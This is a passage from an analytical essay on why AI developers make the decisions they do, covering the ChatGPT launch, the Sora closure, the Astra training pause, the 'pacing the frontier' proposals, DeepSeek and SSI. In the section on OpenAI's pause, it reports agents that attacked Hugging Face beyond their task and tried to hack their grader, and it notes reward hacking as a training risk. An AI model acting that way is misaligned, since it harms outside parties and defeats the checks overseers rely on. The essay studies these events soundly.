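If money had been the main aim, the founders would probably not have started with a non-profit and would have had less reason to keep writing to each other about DeepMind. So the evidence that money was mainly a means is fairly strong, though Brockman at least also hoped to get rich. The evidence that Google was decisive is weaker. Competition with Google explains the founders' hurry better than it explains the change of structure, because once they believed that AGI would take billions of dollars of hardware, donations would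 have been inadequate even without a rival.

Rivalry with Google also contributed to Microsoft's decision to invest in OpenAI. According to O'Brien, Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that most people at the company were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims.

### A chatbot in two weeks

In mid-November 2022 OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4 and was planning to release it early the next year, along with a few chatbots. Executives then told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model in two weeks instead of waiting for GPT-4. Some employees expected a chatbot built on old technology to seem boring.

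No memo from those days is public, so the case depends on accounts from anonymous insiders. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints a *New York Times* column by Kevin Roose from about two months after the launch. Roose's sources gave two reasons for the decision: some executives worried that a rival would upstage them with its own chatbot, and an early release would produce feedback for improving GPT-4.

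The rival was Anthropic, according to a Reuters report of June 2026 carried by Inside Retail. Four people told Reuters that rumours about a chatbot there had galvanized Altman. OpenAI had been considering a March 2023 launch, so the rumours seem to have brought the date forward by more than three months.

These two accounts probably aren't fully independent, because some of the same people may have spoken to both reporters. Reuters' sources were also recalling events from more than three years earlier, when the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic had become well known. Roose's sources had less reason to exaggerate Anthropic's role and mentioned only "rival companies." In both accounts, though, fear of a rival changed the date.

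The other explanations account poorly for the timing. OpenAI can hardly have chosen the date for expected sales, since ChatGPT launched free and without advertisements, and a chatbot from Meta had flopped a few months earlier. Wanting feedback could explain launching before GPT-4, but not doing so within two weeks.

It is harder to say what OpenAI's executives were afraid of losing. Anthropic's chatbot wasn't on sale and had taken no customers. The executives may have wanted the credit for being first, or thought that whoever was first would keep the customers. No public evidence shows which of these motives they had.

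The decision also had little to do with which capabilities OpenAI was building. One group was already working on a "super-assistant," and the co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Rumours about Anthropic therefore explain only the timing of ChatGPT's release in November.

### What sudden demand changed

Within two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to Roose, and it kept running out of computing power. Altman put the cost of an average conversation at "single-digit cents." At five cents a visit, that would cost $250,000 a day. Nobody had expected ChatGPT to earn much, but it now needed revenue to cover its costs. OpenAI soon introduced a $20 monthly subscription and made a $10 billion deal with Microsoft.

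Google changed course even more visibly. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* relays a *New York Times* report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help build AI products before a conference in May 2023. According to a Bloomberg report summarized by The Decoder, Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users, though it could have left its chatbots in the laboratory or kept them as experiments.

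Google moved its own people, so this is better evidence about direction than the ChatGPT launch. It also favours the commercial explanation quite strongly. One planned feature would let YouTube creators swap their clothes or the landscape behind them, which might keep people on YouTube but would do almost nothing to bring AGI closer.

Google had a commercial reason not to move so fast. Android Authority noted that a Google chatbot could reduce the company's advertising revenue, since people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an ad. But if people were going to use chatbots anyway, Google would lose those clicks even without launching its own, and it would lose the users too if they went to OpenAI's. A company trying to protect its revenue could therefore reasonably launch a product that hurts its existing business.

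The research explanation does little to account for the timing. Roose mentions in his column that rivals at bigger companies complained that ChatGPT's underlying technology wasn't especially new. Google changed its plans when the public response showed that people wanted such a product.

Reuters reports that rivals have also influenced which capabilities developers work on. Around late 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw OpenAI's early success with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and moved researchers to work on them. A year later, OpenAI put more resources into its programming agent, Codex, after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code. Both decisions look like racing, but Anthropic could also see from OpenAI's models that the method worked, and OpenAI could see from Claude Code that businesses would pay for a programming agent.

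### The closure of Sora

By the end of 2025 OpenAI was the company under threat, and in December Altman declared his own "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed to keep subscription revenue growing to satisfy investors.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its Sora app. It had launched the app six months earlier as a kind of social network for AI videos, and had suggested that the model behind it might be video's equivalent of GPT-3.5. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. Downloads had fallen by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*.

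The closure covered the app, the website and the service for software developers, and OpenAI also decided against offering video in ChatGPT. It had already limited free users to six videos a day. Instead of closing the product, it could have raised prices, kept only the service for paying studios, or waited for cheaper methods. Google and several well-funded start-ups stayed in the video business.

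The decision seems to have been sudden, or at least closely guarded. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* notes that OpenAI announced new safety tools for the app two days before the closure. Staff from Disney, which had agreed to license characters for Sora, reportedly learned of the decision half an hour after a joint meeting. The suddenness doesn't favour either explanation, because executives can change their minds quickly for any reason.

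The most useful evidence is an instruction that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave employees the week before. She told them the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to CNBC reporting cited in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time, and it was behind Anthropic in programming tools.

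Most of the facts that commentators cited at the time fit both the commercial and the race explanation:

| Fact | Commercial explanation | Race explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sora used a lot of scarce computing power | Other products could earn more from the same chips | The same chips could help to train the next model |
| Downloads fell by 45% | Revenue was unlikely to catch up with costs | Sora would not help to pay for research |
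| Anthropic led in programming | OpenAI was losing business customers | Programming agents speed up AI research |
| A stock-market listing was coming | Investors dislike losses and lawsuits | The listing would raise money for the race |
| OpenAI gave up Disney's planned $1 billion | The sum was small for OpenAI | The sum was small for OpenAI |
| Simo named coding and business users as the priorities | Both priorities fit | Coding fits, but business users fit only as a source of money |
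| Sora's researchers moved to simulating the physical world | Fits if OpenAI expected to sell robotics software later | Fits if OpenAI considered this a route to AGI |

The Disney deal was less important than it looks. Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, not to pay $1 billion for videos, and no money had changed hands. Tech Brew's *OpenAI gives up on Hollywood dreams* points out that OpenAI had just raised $110 billion and added $10 billion more that week, so Disney's investment would have been less than 1% of the total. The deal also ended because of the closure rather than through a separate decision.

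### Where Sora's chips went

Simo's instruction is the evidence that best distinguishes the explanations. A developer that mainly wanted to reach AGI first would also want its chips back, but it would be more likely to say it needed them for AI research or the next model than for business users. My rough judgement is that such an instruction is about twice as likely from a company following its revenue as from one racing to AGI. If that is right, it doubles the odds in favour of the commercial explanation.

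It is hard to draw a stronger conclusion, partly because OpenAI also gave its staff and the public other reasons. A spokesperson said the Sora team would continue "world simulation research" to help robots with physical tasks, and TechFinitive reports that staff heard about a refocus on robotics and other long-term projects. Simo's job title changed to "AGI Deployment," though a new title is weak evidence of a change in priorities. Tech Brew connected the freed resources to the company's next family of models, codenamed Spud. But Axios reported that Spud's initial development was already complete, so some of the chips may have gone to finishing the models or running them for customers.

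World simulation matters more for the research explanation, which predicted that OpenAI wouldn't drop video while the methods were still improving. OpenAI didn't drop it entirely, since it closed the product but kept the research team. Closing the product would have freed a lot of computing power even if the researchers kept all of theirs, because it was presumably generating videos for millions of people. OpenAI seems to have judged the product on commercial grounds while giving the research more time.

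The evidence moderately favours the commercial explanation. OpenAI closed a costly product whose use was falling and said it would serve businesses instead, as that explanation predicts for video. This conclusion depends heavily on an instruction to employees that leaked to the press, and executives who expect leaks before a stock market listing have some reason to sound businesslike.

### Mathematics after the side quests

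Research mathematics also looks like a side project, but OpenAI kept doing it and produced two results in 2026 that have no obvious buyers. In May, one of its internal models disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, computers can't efficiently do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods.

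OpenAI may have given up little to produce the proofs. Training a model that can do such work is expensive, but the same model also writes software, and an attempt on a particular problem may be cheap. If it took 1,000 chips for two weeks at $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $670,000, less than a hundredth of one percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025. The chip count, duration and price are invented, and the real ones could be far higher. But if they are even roughly right, Simo's order and the proofs don't conflict, because finding a proof once takes far less compute than serving Sora to millions of people.

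The public record of the mathematics effort includes no budget, memo or testimony, and nothing comparable to the 2017 emails, so each possible motive has to be judged on indirect evidence.

**Carry-over to programming.** Practice in mathematics might make a model better at reasoning in general, and computers can check many of the answers. These are good reasons to train on mathematics but poor reasons to attack a famous conjecture, because training requires thousands of problems of suitable difficulty and one more solved problem adds almost nothing. Someone who worked on training tasks also told Barber and Denain that skill in mathematics carries over less well than other skills.

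**Advertising to investors.** Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician, told AFP in June that the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), which carries the interview, notes that Anthropic and SpaceX were then moving towards stock-market listings, with OpenAI believed to be close behind. However, Harris is a critic without inside knowledge, and companies were announcing so much in 2026 that a mathematical proof was bound to appear near some financial event.

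Brockman's 2017 journal supports Harris better than the timing does. In it, Brockman guessed that fundraising would be a "totally diff world" after OpenAI had shown off its robot hand and its team of Dota players, even though hardly anybody wanted to buy a program that played Dota. So at least one of OpenAI's leaders already expected impressive, unprofitable demonstrations to bring in money. It doesn't follow that OpenAI did the research for that reason, or that Brockman thought the same about theorems nine years later.

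A famous proof earns prestige among researchers, including people OpenAI would like to hire. Musk told his co-founders in February 2016 that they needed a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. The prestige and advertising explanations predict nearly the same behaviour, namely work on famous problems and loud announcements. If OpenAI put a lot of effort into results that specialists admire but investors have never heard of, that would favour prestige over advertising.

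In a July 2017 email, Sutskever predicted that within three years AI should solve a long-standing unproven theorem. He also asked how to build a system that could discover deep causes and "act as a scientist." OpenAI had no investors then, so its interest in scientific problems predates any stock-market listing. But in the same email he also asked for more chips and staff, and said that funding needs would grow in step with results.

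### What the mathematicians objected to

Mathematicians have complained about how AI companies choose and use problems. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands, and its shared principles took several months to agree on. Leiden University (2026) says one theme is that mathematics is rooted in human understanding, and quotes praise from the Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze.

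In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The signatories aren't simply hostile to AI. In late May, OpenAI had published a video in which Tao praised what its products could do for research.

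The declaration is evidence about behaviour more than motives, since the signatories know which problems the companies work on but not what executives say in private. If OpenAI were mainly interested in mathematics itself, it would probably put more effort into explaining its proofs and into problems that would teach mathematicians something, whether or not they were famous. The behaviour that the signatories describe counts against that kind of scientific interest, but a researcher who was sincerely curious about whether a machine can settle the Unique Games Conjecture, and cared little about the conjecture itself, would also treat famous problems as a benchmark.

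So carry-over to programming probably explains much of the training, while a mixture of publicity and curiosity about AI explains why OpenAI aimed its models at famous problems. The evidence slightly favours publicity over curiosity, mainly because an old note shows that OpenAI's leaders had already thought of demonstrations as publicity. But it is too thin to settle which mattered more, or whether the publicity was aimed at investors or recruits.

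The mathematics verdict is also the one that a single internal document could most easily overturn:

| Decision | Verdict | Strength of the evidence | Document that would most change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI seeks investors, 2017–2019 | Money was mainly a means of building AGI, and fear of Google added urgency | Fairly strong on money as a means, weaker on Google | A firm written offer of enough donations, which the founders refused because they wanted equity |
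| OpenAI launches ChatGPT, 2022 | Fear of a rival set the date | Moderate, because all the sources are anonymous | A message from Altman in mid-November 2022 giving a different reason for the two-week deadline |
| Google responds, 2022–2023 | Google moved staff mainly to protect its existing business | Fairly strong | Minutes in which executives justify the moves by the need to reach AGI first |
| OpenAI closes Sora, 2026 | Commercial priorities mattered most | Moderate | A record showing that most of the freed chips went to internal AI research with no expected sales or savings |
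| OpenAI pursues famous proofs, 2026 | Carry-over explains the training, and publicity or curiosity about AI explains the choice of problems | Weak | The mathematics team's budget request, with the benefits it promised |

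## Decisions to hold back or slow down

When a developer holds back a finished model or stops a training run, it usually gives up sales, its position against rivals, or both. These decisions are therefore unusually good evidence of motives, because outsiders can compare the company's stated reason with what it expected to lose at the time.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept to itself

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. It decided to use the model for safety research first, and began offering it to customers only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said he feared a launch would set off a race.

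The decision turned out to be extremely expensive, because ChatGPT was so successful when OpenAI launched it that November. But OpenAI didn't expect that success, and Anthropic probably didn't either. Anthropic knowingly gave up only the chance to be first with a product of uncertain value. Even so, neither the commercial nor the race explanation predicts that a young company with almost no revenue would keep a leading chatbot to itself.

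The date of Claude's release is less informative. Anthropic released it when doing so would no longer push the frontier forward, which fits its stated reason for waiting, but by then ChatGPT had also shown that people would pay for a chatbot.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back didn't prevent a race. Rumours about the chatbot seem to have hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT. This gives AI companies good reason to doubt that slowing down on their own will prevent a race.

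### Who should want a speed limit?

If a race drives development, we would expect developers to refuse to slow down alone but welcome a rule that binds everyone, whereas if revenue drives it, we would expect them to resist rules that cut sales, or to favour rules that burden smaller rivals.

The first prediction is weaker evidence for the race explanation than it looks, because a company interested only in revenue might behave the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' simplified model of the market, falling three and a half months behind two equal rivals roughly halves a developer's sales, but if all three slow down together, none of them loses market share.

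A company's preferences about the details of a proposed rule reveal more about its motives. A company protecting its revenue should prefer limits on research to limits on sales, while one that wants to be first should prefer the reverse. The company protecting its revenue should also want compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Whichever company is ahead gains more than its rivals from a rule that slows everyone, because the rule makes the leader harder to overtake.

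The research explanation has less to say about restraint. It predicts a pause mainly when a method stops working properly.

### Mythos and the value of a head start

By May 2026 Anthropic was keeping its model Mythos from the public because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a British government test in which Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated multi-step break-in to a computer network. The paper also reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

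Landolt and colleagues use game theory to study this kind of staged release. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Releasing a new model to both on the same day therefore favors the attacker. Early access gives defenders time for this extra work, and Landolt and colleagues find that it is the best policy for both the developer and the defenders.

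That result depends on the model defining the developer's payoff as the defenders' welfare minus the cost of delaying the public release. A developer that cared only about sales would give the defenders' welfare no weight. The model therefore shows that early access for defenders is a sensible policy for a developer that wants to prevent attacks, but it doesn't show that the policy is profitable or even costless. Some of the model's inputs are also estimates from a panel of language models.

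A limited release has commercial benefits too. Organisations with early access may become customers, and withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is. Without figures for the sales Anthropic postponed, the Mythos restrictions are only moderate evidence that it put safety first.

Government pressure doesn't easily explain the initial restriction. Axios described the White House in May as *preparing* to become a gatekeeper for powerful models, partly in response to Mythos. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the government acted in June, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. The June withdrawal was compulsory, so it isn't evidence of Anthropic's motives.

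### OpenAI stops training for two weeks

OpenAI's pause in August affected a model's development as well as its release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level in the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

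Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage in which models practise on graded tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI gave no start date.

The company was also reacting to an incident in which a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

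OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If both run on a fixed stock of chips, monitoring takes about a sixth of the computing that other work used to get (20 units of every 120). The two-week pause probably set OpenAI back less. In Zhang and colleagues' simplified market, a delay would have to be about seven times as long to halve a developer's sales. Holding back the largest run could set OpenAI back far more, depending on how long the hold lasts.

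OpenAI's stated reason for slowing Astra's release came from a framework it had first published in December 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The safety explanation is more credible because the framework predates the decision, although OpenAI also judged whether Astra might have crossed the framework's threshold.

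*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI slowed down after an embarrassing failure rather than when its staff first raised concerns.

The developer also had a research reason to stop. A model that can hack its grader can earn rewards without learning the task, so more training may make it better at cheating. A developer would want to fix that before paying for its largest run, even if it didn't care about the harm its agents did to other companies.

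The pause only delayed Astra. OpenAI had said all along that it would eventually release the model, and on 1 September *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the release would come with that restriction.

### Nobody wants to slow down alone

On 28 July, shortly before OpenAI announced its pause, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,171 signatories. It warns that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to control the results. It adds that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ..."

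The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, so some of the people describing the pressure also decide how to respond to it. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

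This is good evidence that many insiders feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence of what they fear losing. "Competitive pressure" could mean losing customers, a race to AGI or ground to China. Fortune (2026) called the pressure commercial, but that was the reporter's description. People who sign such statements are probably also more worried about AI than their colleagues.

Amodei pointed to commercial incentives in a January essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that there were trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI, and that "this is the trap," because that much money makes it very hard to impose any restraint. In June he asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

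His September essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes the most detailed case for a common limit. It proposes three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

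Anthropic committed to the first step alone but made no such commitment to slow its models' progress, which is part of the second step. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

This plan is close to what the race explanation predicts, but a company protecting its sales could also have written it. Another argument in the essay favours the race explanation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a national security risk. That concern is about who has the most capable AI, regardless of who has the most customers.

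By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's models were three months ahead of its American rivals', it could slow down by three months on its own and still be level with them. Either Anthropic thought its lead was too small for this or it wanted to keep the lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown.

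### Nine hours of agreement

Within nine hours of the essay's publication on 12 September, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it. Musk's and Altman's support counts against the theory that the proposed slowdown was only a leader's attempt to freeze its lead, since their companies would have been stuck behind. But endorsing the essay committed them to almost nothing. David Sacks, a former Trump official, noticed this and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick.

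Altman came closest to accepting the challenge. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he promised to admit outside evaluators too and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

Jensen Huang had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay, according to Parekh. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so his position fits the commercial explanation well. Yet on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

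Huang could sign the accord because it sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that companies promise internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding." Companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to, and Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start."

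The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also supported building data centres rapidly, which would give developers more computing power. The signatures are therefore weak evidence for any explanation, since a developer could sign a pact that requires so little whether it was racing, following revenue or worried about safety.

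### What companies released after calling for a slowdown

The industry appears to have kept competing after the accord. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a set of products, including a new personal assistant. In November Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the much higher score on the Remote Labor Index. By early December OpenAI had updated Astra to GPT-6.2.

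A model release in November doesn't show that the calls for a slowdown were insincere, because the model may have finished most of its training before September. A slower pace would take months to show in release dates. Amodei had also written that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Better evidence would be when developers started and stopped their large training runs, and how much progress they had expected without a slowdown.

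OpenAI delayed its stock-market listing that autumn. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. The delay meant giving up a chance to raise money from the public, but this was less of a sacrifice because OpenAI had another source of funding. At the end of September, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

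There is little evidence of how customers reacted. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports some alarm among start-ups that use the companies' models. That suggests even talking about a slowdown can hurt business, but alarmed customers may not leave, and large companies may react differently from start-ups. The case against the commercial explanation would be stronger if many customers had left and the developers had slowed down anyway.

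### Fear, government, chips or shareholders

When OpenAI paused in August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) listed several possible reasons for the industry's new caution. Companies might be trying to shut out rivals, cut spending before going public, or cope with a chip shortage. Or they might be frightened by what their models could do.

A chip shortage could explain why OpenAI would postpone its largest run, but not why it would use scarce computing power for monitoring or why it moved safety research into the new secure environments before other work.

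Caution before a listing is a more plausible explanation, because a company about to sell shares wants to avoid another hacking incident or an expensive training run that fails. But OpenAI's listing moved further into the future as its safety work grew. Amodei also published a second essay on 30 November, at the end of the month in which Anthropic sold its shares, and a wish to reassure buyers before the sale can't easily explain that essay.

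Government pressure probably mattered, especially to how companies released models. The White House had already forced Anthropic's best models off the market, and it met the leading developers again three days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra. Yet the June executive order provided only for voluntary tests before release and ruled out mandatory licences, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Stopping internal training for two weeks went well beyond what the order requested. In September, Berkowitz suggested that the companies were trying to avoid a crackdown whose terms they hadn't chosen. That motive could explain the endorsements better than it explains the August pause.

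The suspicion that large developers want to shut out small ones needs a more careful test. Suppose a team of resident evaluators costs $20 million a year. That would be a negligible expense for Anthropic but a fifth of revenue for a start-up that brings in $100 million a year. (The cost and the start-up are invented.) A rule that applies only to the most capable models would spare that start-up, so its effect on competition depends on which models lawmakers decide to cover. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories already had complaints about the government's unpublished testing rules.

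Amodei's second essay offers some evidence against this suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's position that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company seeking rules mainly for its own protection would want the opposite on both points. But supporting those positions in an essay requires little sacrifice, and the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic spent money or political goodwill to defend them in Congress.

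Safety concerns, triggered by the recent incident, best explain OpenAI's August pause. Safety is hard to separate from political pressure as a motive for the September endorsements. Fear of what the models might do is compatible with all three explanations of what developers build, because it can explain why a company hesitates without explaining why it moved so fast beforehand.

### How much has Anthropic given up?

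In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The 2022 decision fits this claim, at least in hindsight. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes events force its decision.

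Amodei defends staying at the front by arguing that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top." For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often then take an interest in the same practice. He admits that leading also accelerates the field, and that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

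If Anthropic could influence others almost as well from second place, a wish to spread good practices would be a weak reason to lead, and revenue or a wish to be first would have to explain the rest of its motivation. Amodei replies that a company has more influence when it leads. The disagreement depends on how much more, which neither he nor his critics have measured.

He also rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. On that view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Both accept that the race with China limits what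 one country can do alone, but they disagree about whether a deal could end it.

### Slower, or in a different direction?

Most of these decisions concern when a model reaches the public or how fast developers improve it. Anthropic had already built the first Claude and Mythos when it held them back, so we can't infer from those decisions why it developed the models' capabilities. Even if a shared limit on the pace of development worked, developers might still work on exactly the same things, only later.

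Proposals about automated AI research single out one capability. The July statement asks the US government to support tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development," not of AI in general. Amodei's second essay proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and lists it separately from pacing the frontier as a whole. If such a limit worked, developers would have to move some chips and staff to other projects.

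This choice of target modestly favours the race explanation. A developer that thinks automated research will decide who leads has a strong reason to keep pursuing it when acting alone, and to want any limit to apply to everyone else too. The commercial explanation can also account for the choice, since a limit on self-improvement would leave companies free to sell programming agents. It less easily explains why the employees cited the risk of people losing control of AI rather than the risk of losing customers.

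OpenAI's August measures also changed the direction of its work a little. The strictest security requirements applied to Astra and anything related to cyberattacks, so those projects waited longest, and safety research resumed first. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI planned to make its future models worse at programming or hacking, and OpenAI later reported that Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.

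It is harder to tell whether the calls for a limit have redirected anything else. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) observed in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had settled what pacing would mean or how to enforce it. By the end of the month, Anthropic said it had taken first steps towards following its own proposed rules voluntarily. Anthropic's limit will have changed little about what the company builds if the share of its research that Claude leads keeps rising as quickly as it did up to August, and if automated research gets as much computing power as the company had planned.

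## Developers with different owners and constraints

OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on customers and investors, so their decisions can't show what they would build if they didn't. If customers and investors set the direction of AI development, developers that lack one or both should build different things.

### DeepSeek before and after outside investors

The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek for about three years, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, that it had no short-term plans to raise money, and that other companies could build the applications. A year earlier, in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said the models weren't directly related to finance.

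DeepSeek still chose much the same capabilities as its American rivals. Liang said in 2024 that the company was betting on mathematics and code first, then on models that handle more than text, and then on language itself. He called mathematics and code "closed, verifiable systems" in which a model could teach itself to a high level, as in the board game Go.

Liang gave this reason, which matches the research explanation, two months before OpenAI introduced o1. His statement is fairly strong evidence that a developer can put programming and mathematics first without pressure from customers or investors. The interview supports the race explanation less well. Liang said he didn't much care how larger companies responded to his prices, though he did want Chinese AI to stop following America's.

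High-Flyer may have had a business motive too. Fortune (2025) reported that the hedge fund had lost money after regulatory crackdowns and turned to AI under further pressure from regulators. This could explain why it wanted an AI laboratory, but not why the laboratory started with mathematics and code.

In 2026, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, including about 20 billion yuan from its founder, Liang, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that it raised nearly $16 billion more in October, partly from state-backed institutions.

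The best evidence of what outside money changed is a leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors in May, which the newsletter The Low Down translated. Liang hasn't confirmed it's genuine. In it, he says DeepSeek has to earn money to survive and hopes for a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year. But he ranks a coding agent above agents for finance or medicine, and says the next model should first be useful to DeepSeek itself, because that is the fastest route to AGI.

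So DeepSeek apparently became more interested in revenue without changing the capability it put first. Liang's emphasis on AI research is weaker evidence of his motives than it looks, because he was speaking at a fundraising meeting, where talk of AGI can help. He also said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much expert-labelled data as its American rivals. A shortage of money can therefore push a developer towards subjects where a computer can check the answers, so funding and methods aren't fully separate causes even here.

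### Investors but no product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had only its research to attract investors. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that SSI had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia's investment was to multiply SSI's computing power by ten within a year. SSI explained that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling."

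By August SSI had raised $7 billion in total, and *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) suggested that the company's first product might be near. The Hebrew report *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) describes the aim as a model that overcomes the memory limits of existing ones and adapts to each user in real time.

This does look like a different direction from programming agents. It also resembles the problem of getting models to keep learning after training, which Liang, in the leaked transcript, wants to solve before general intelligence. Two developers under little pressure from customers may therefore share an interest in a capability that isn't yet a product. But Liang also says the whole world is researching this problem and the work needs few chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic could be doing just as much of it without outsiders noticing.

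Safe Superintelligence's investors didn't require sales, though they may expect a very valuable product later. Nvidia has a further reason to invest, because a laboratory with ten times the computing power needs a lot of chips.

### Advertising and philanthropy

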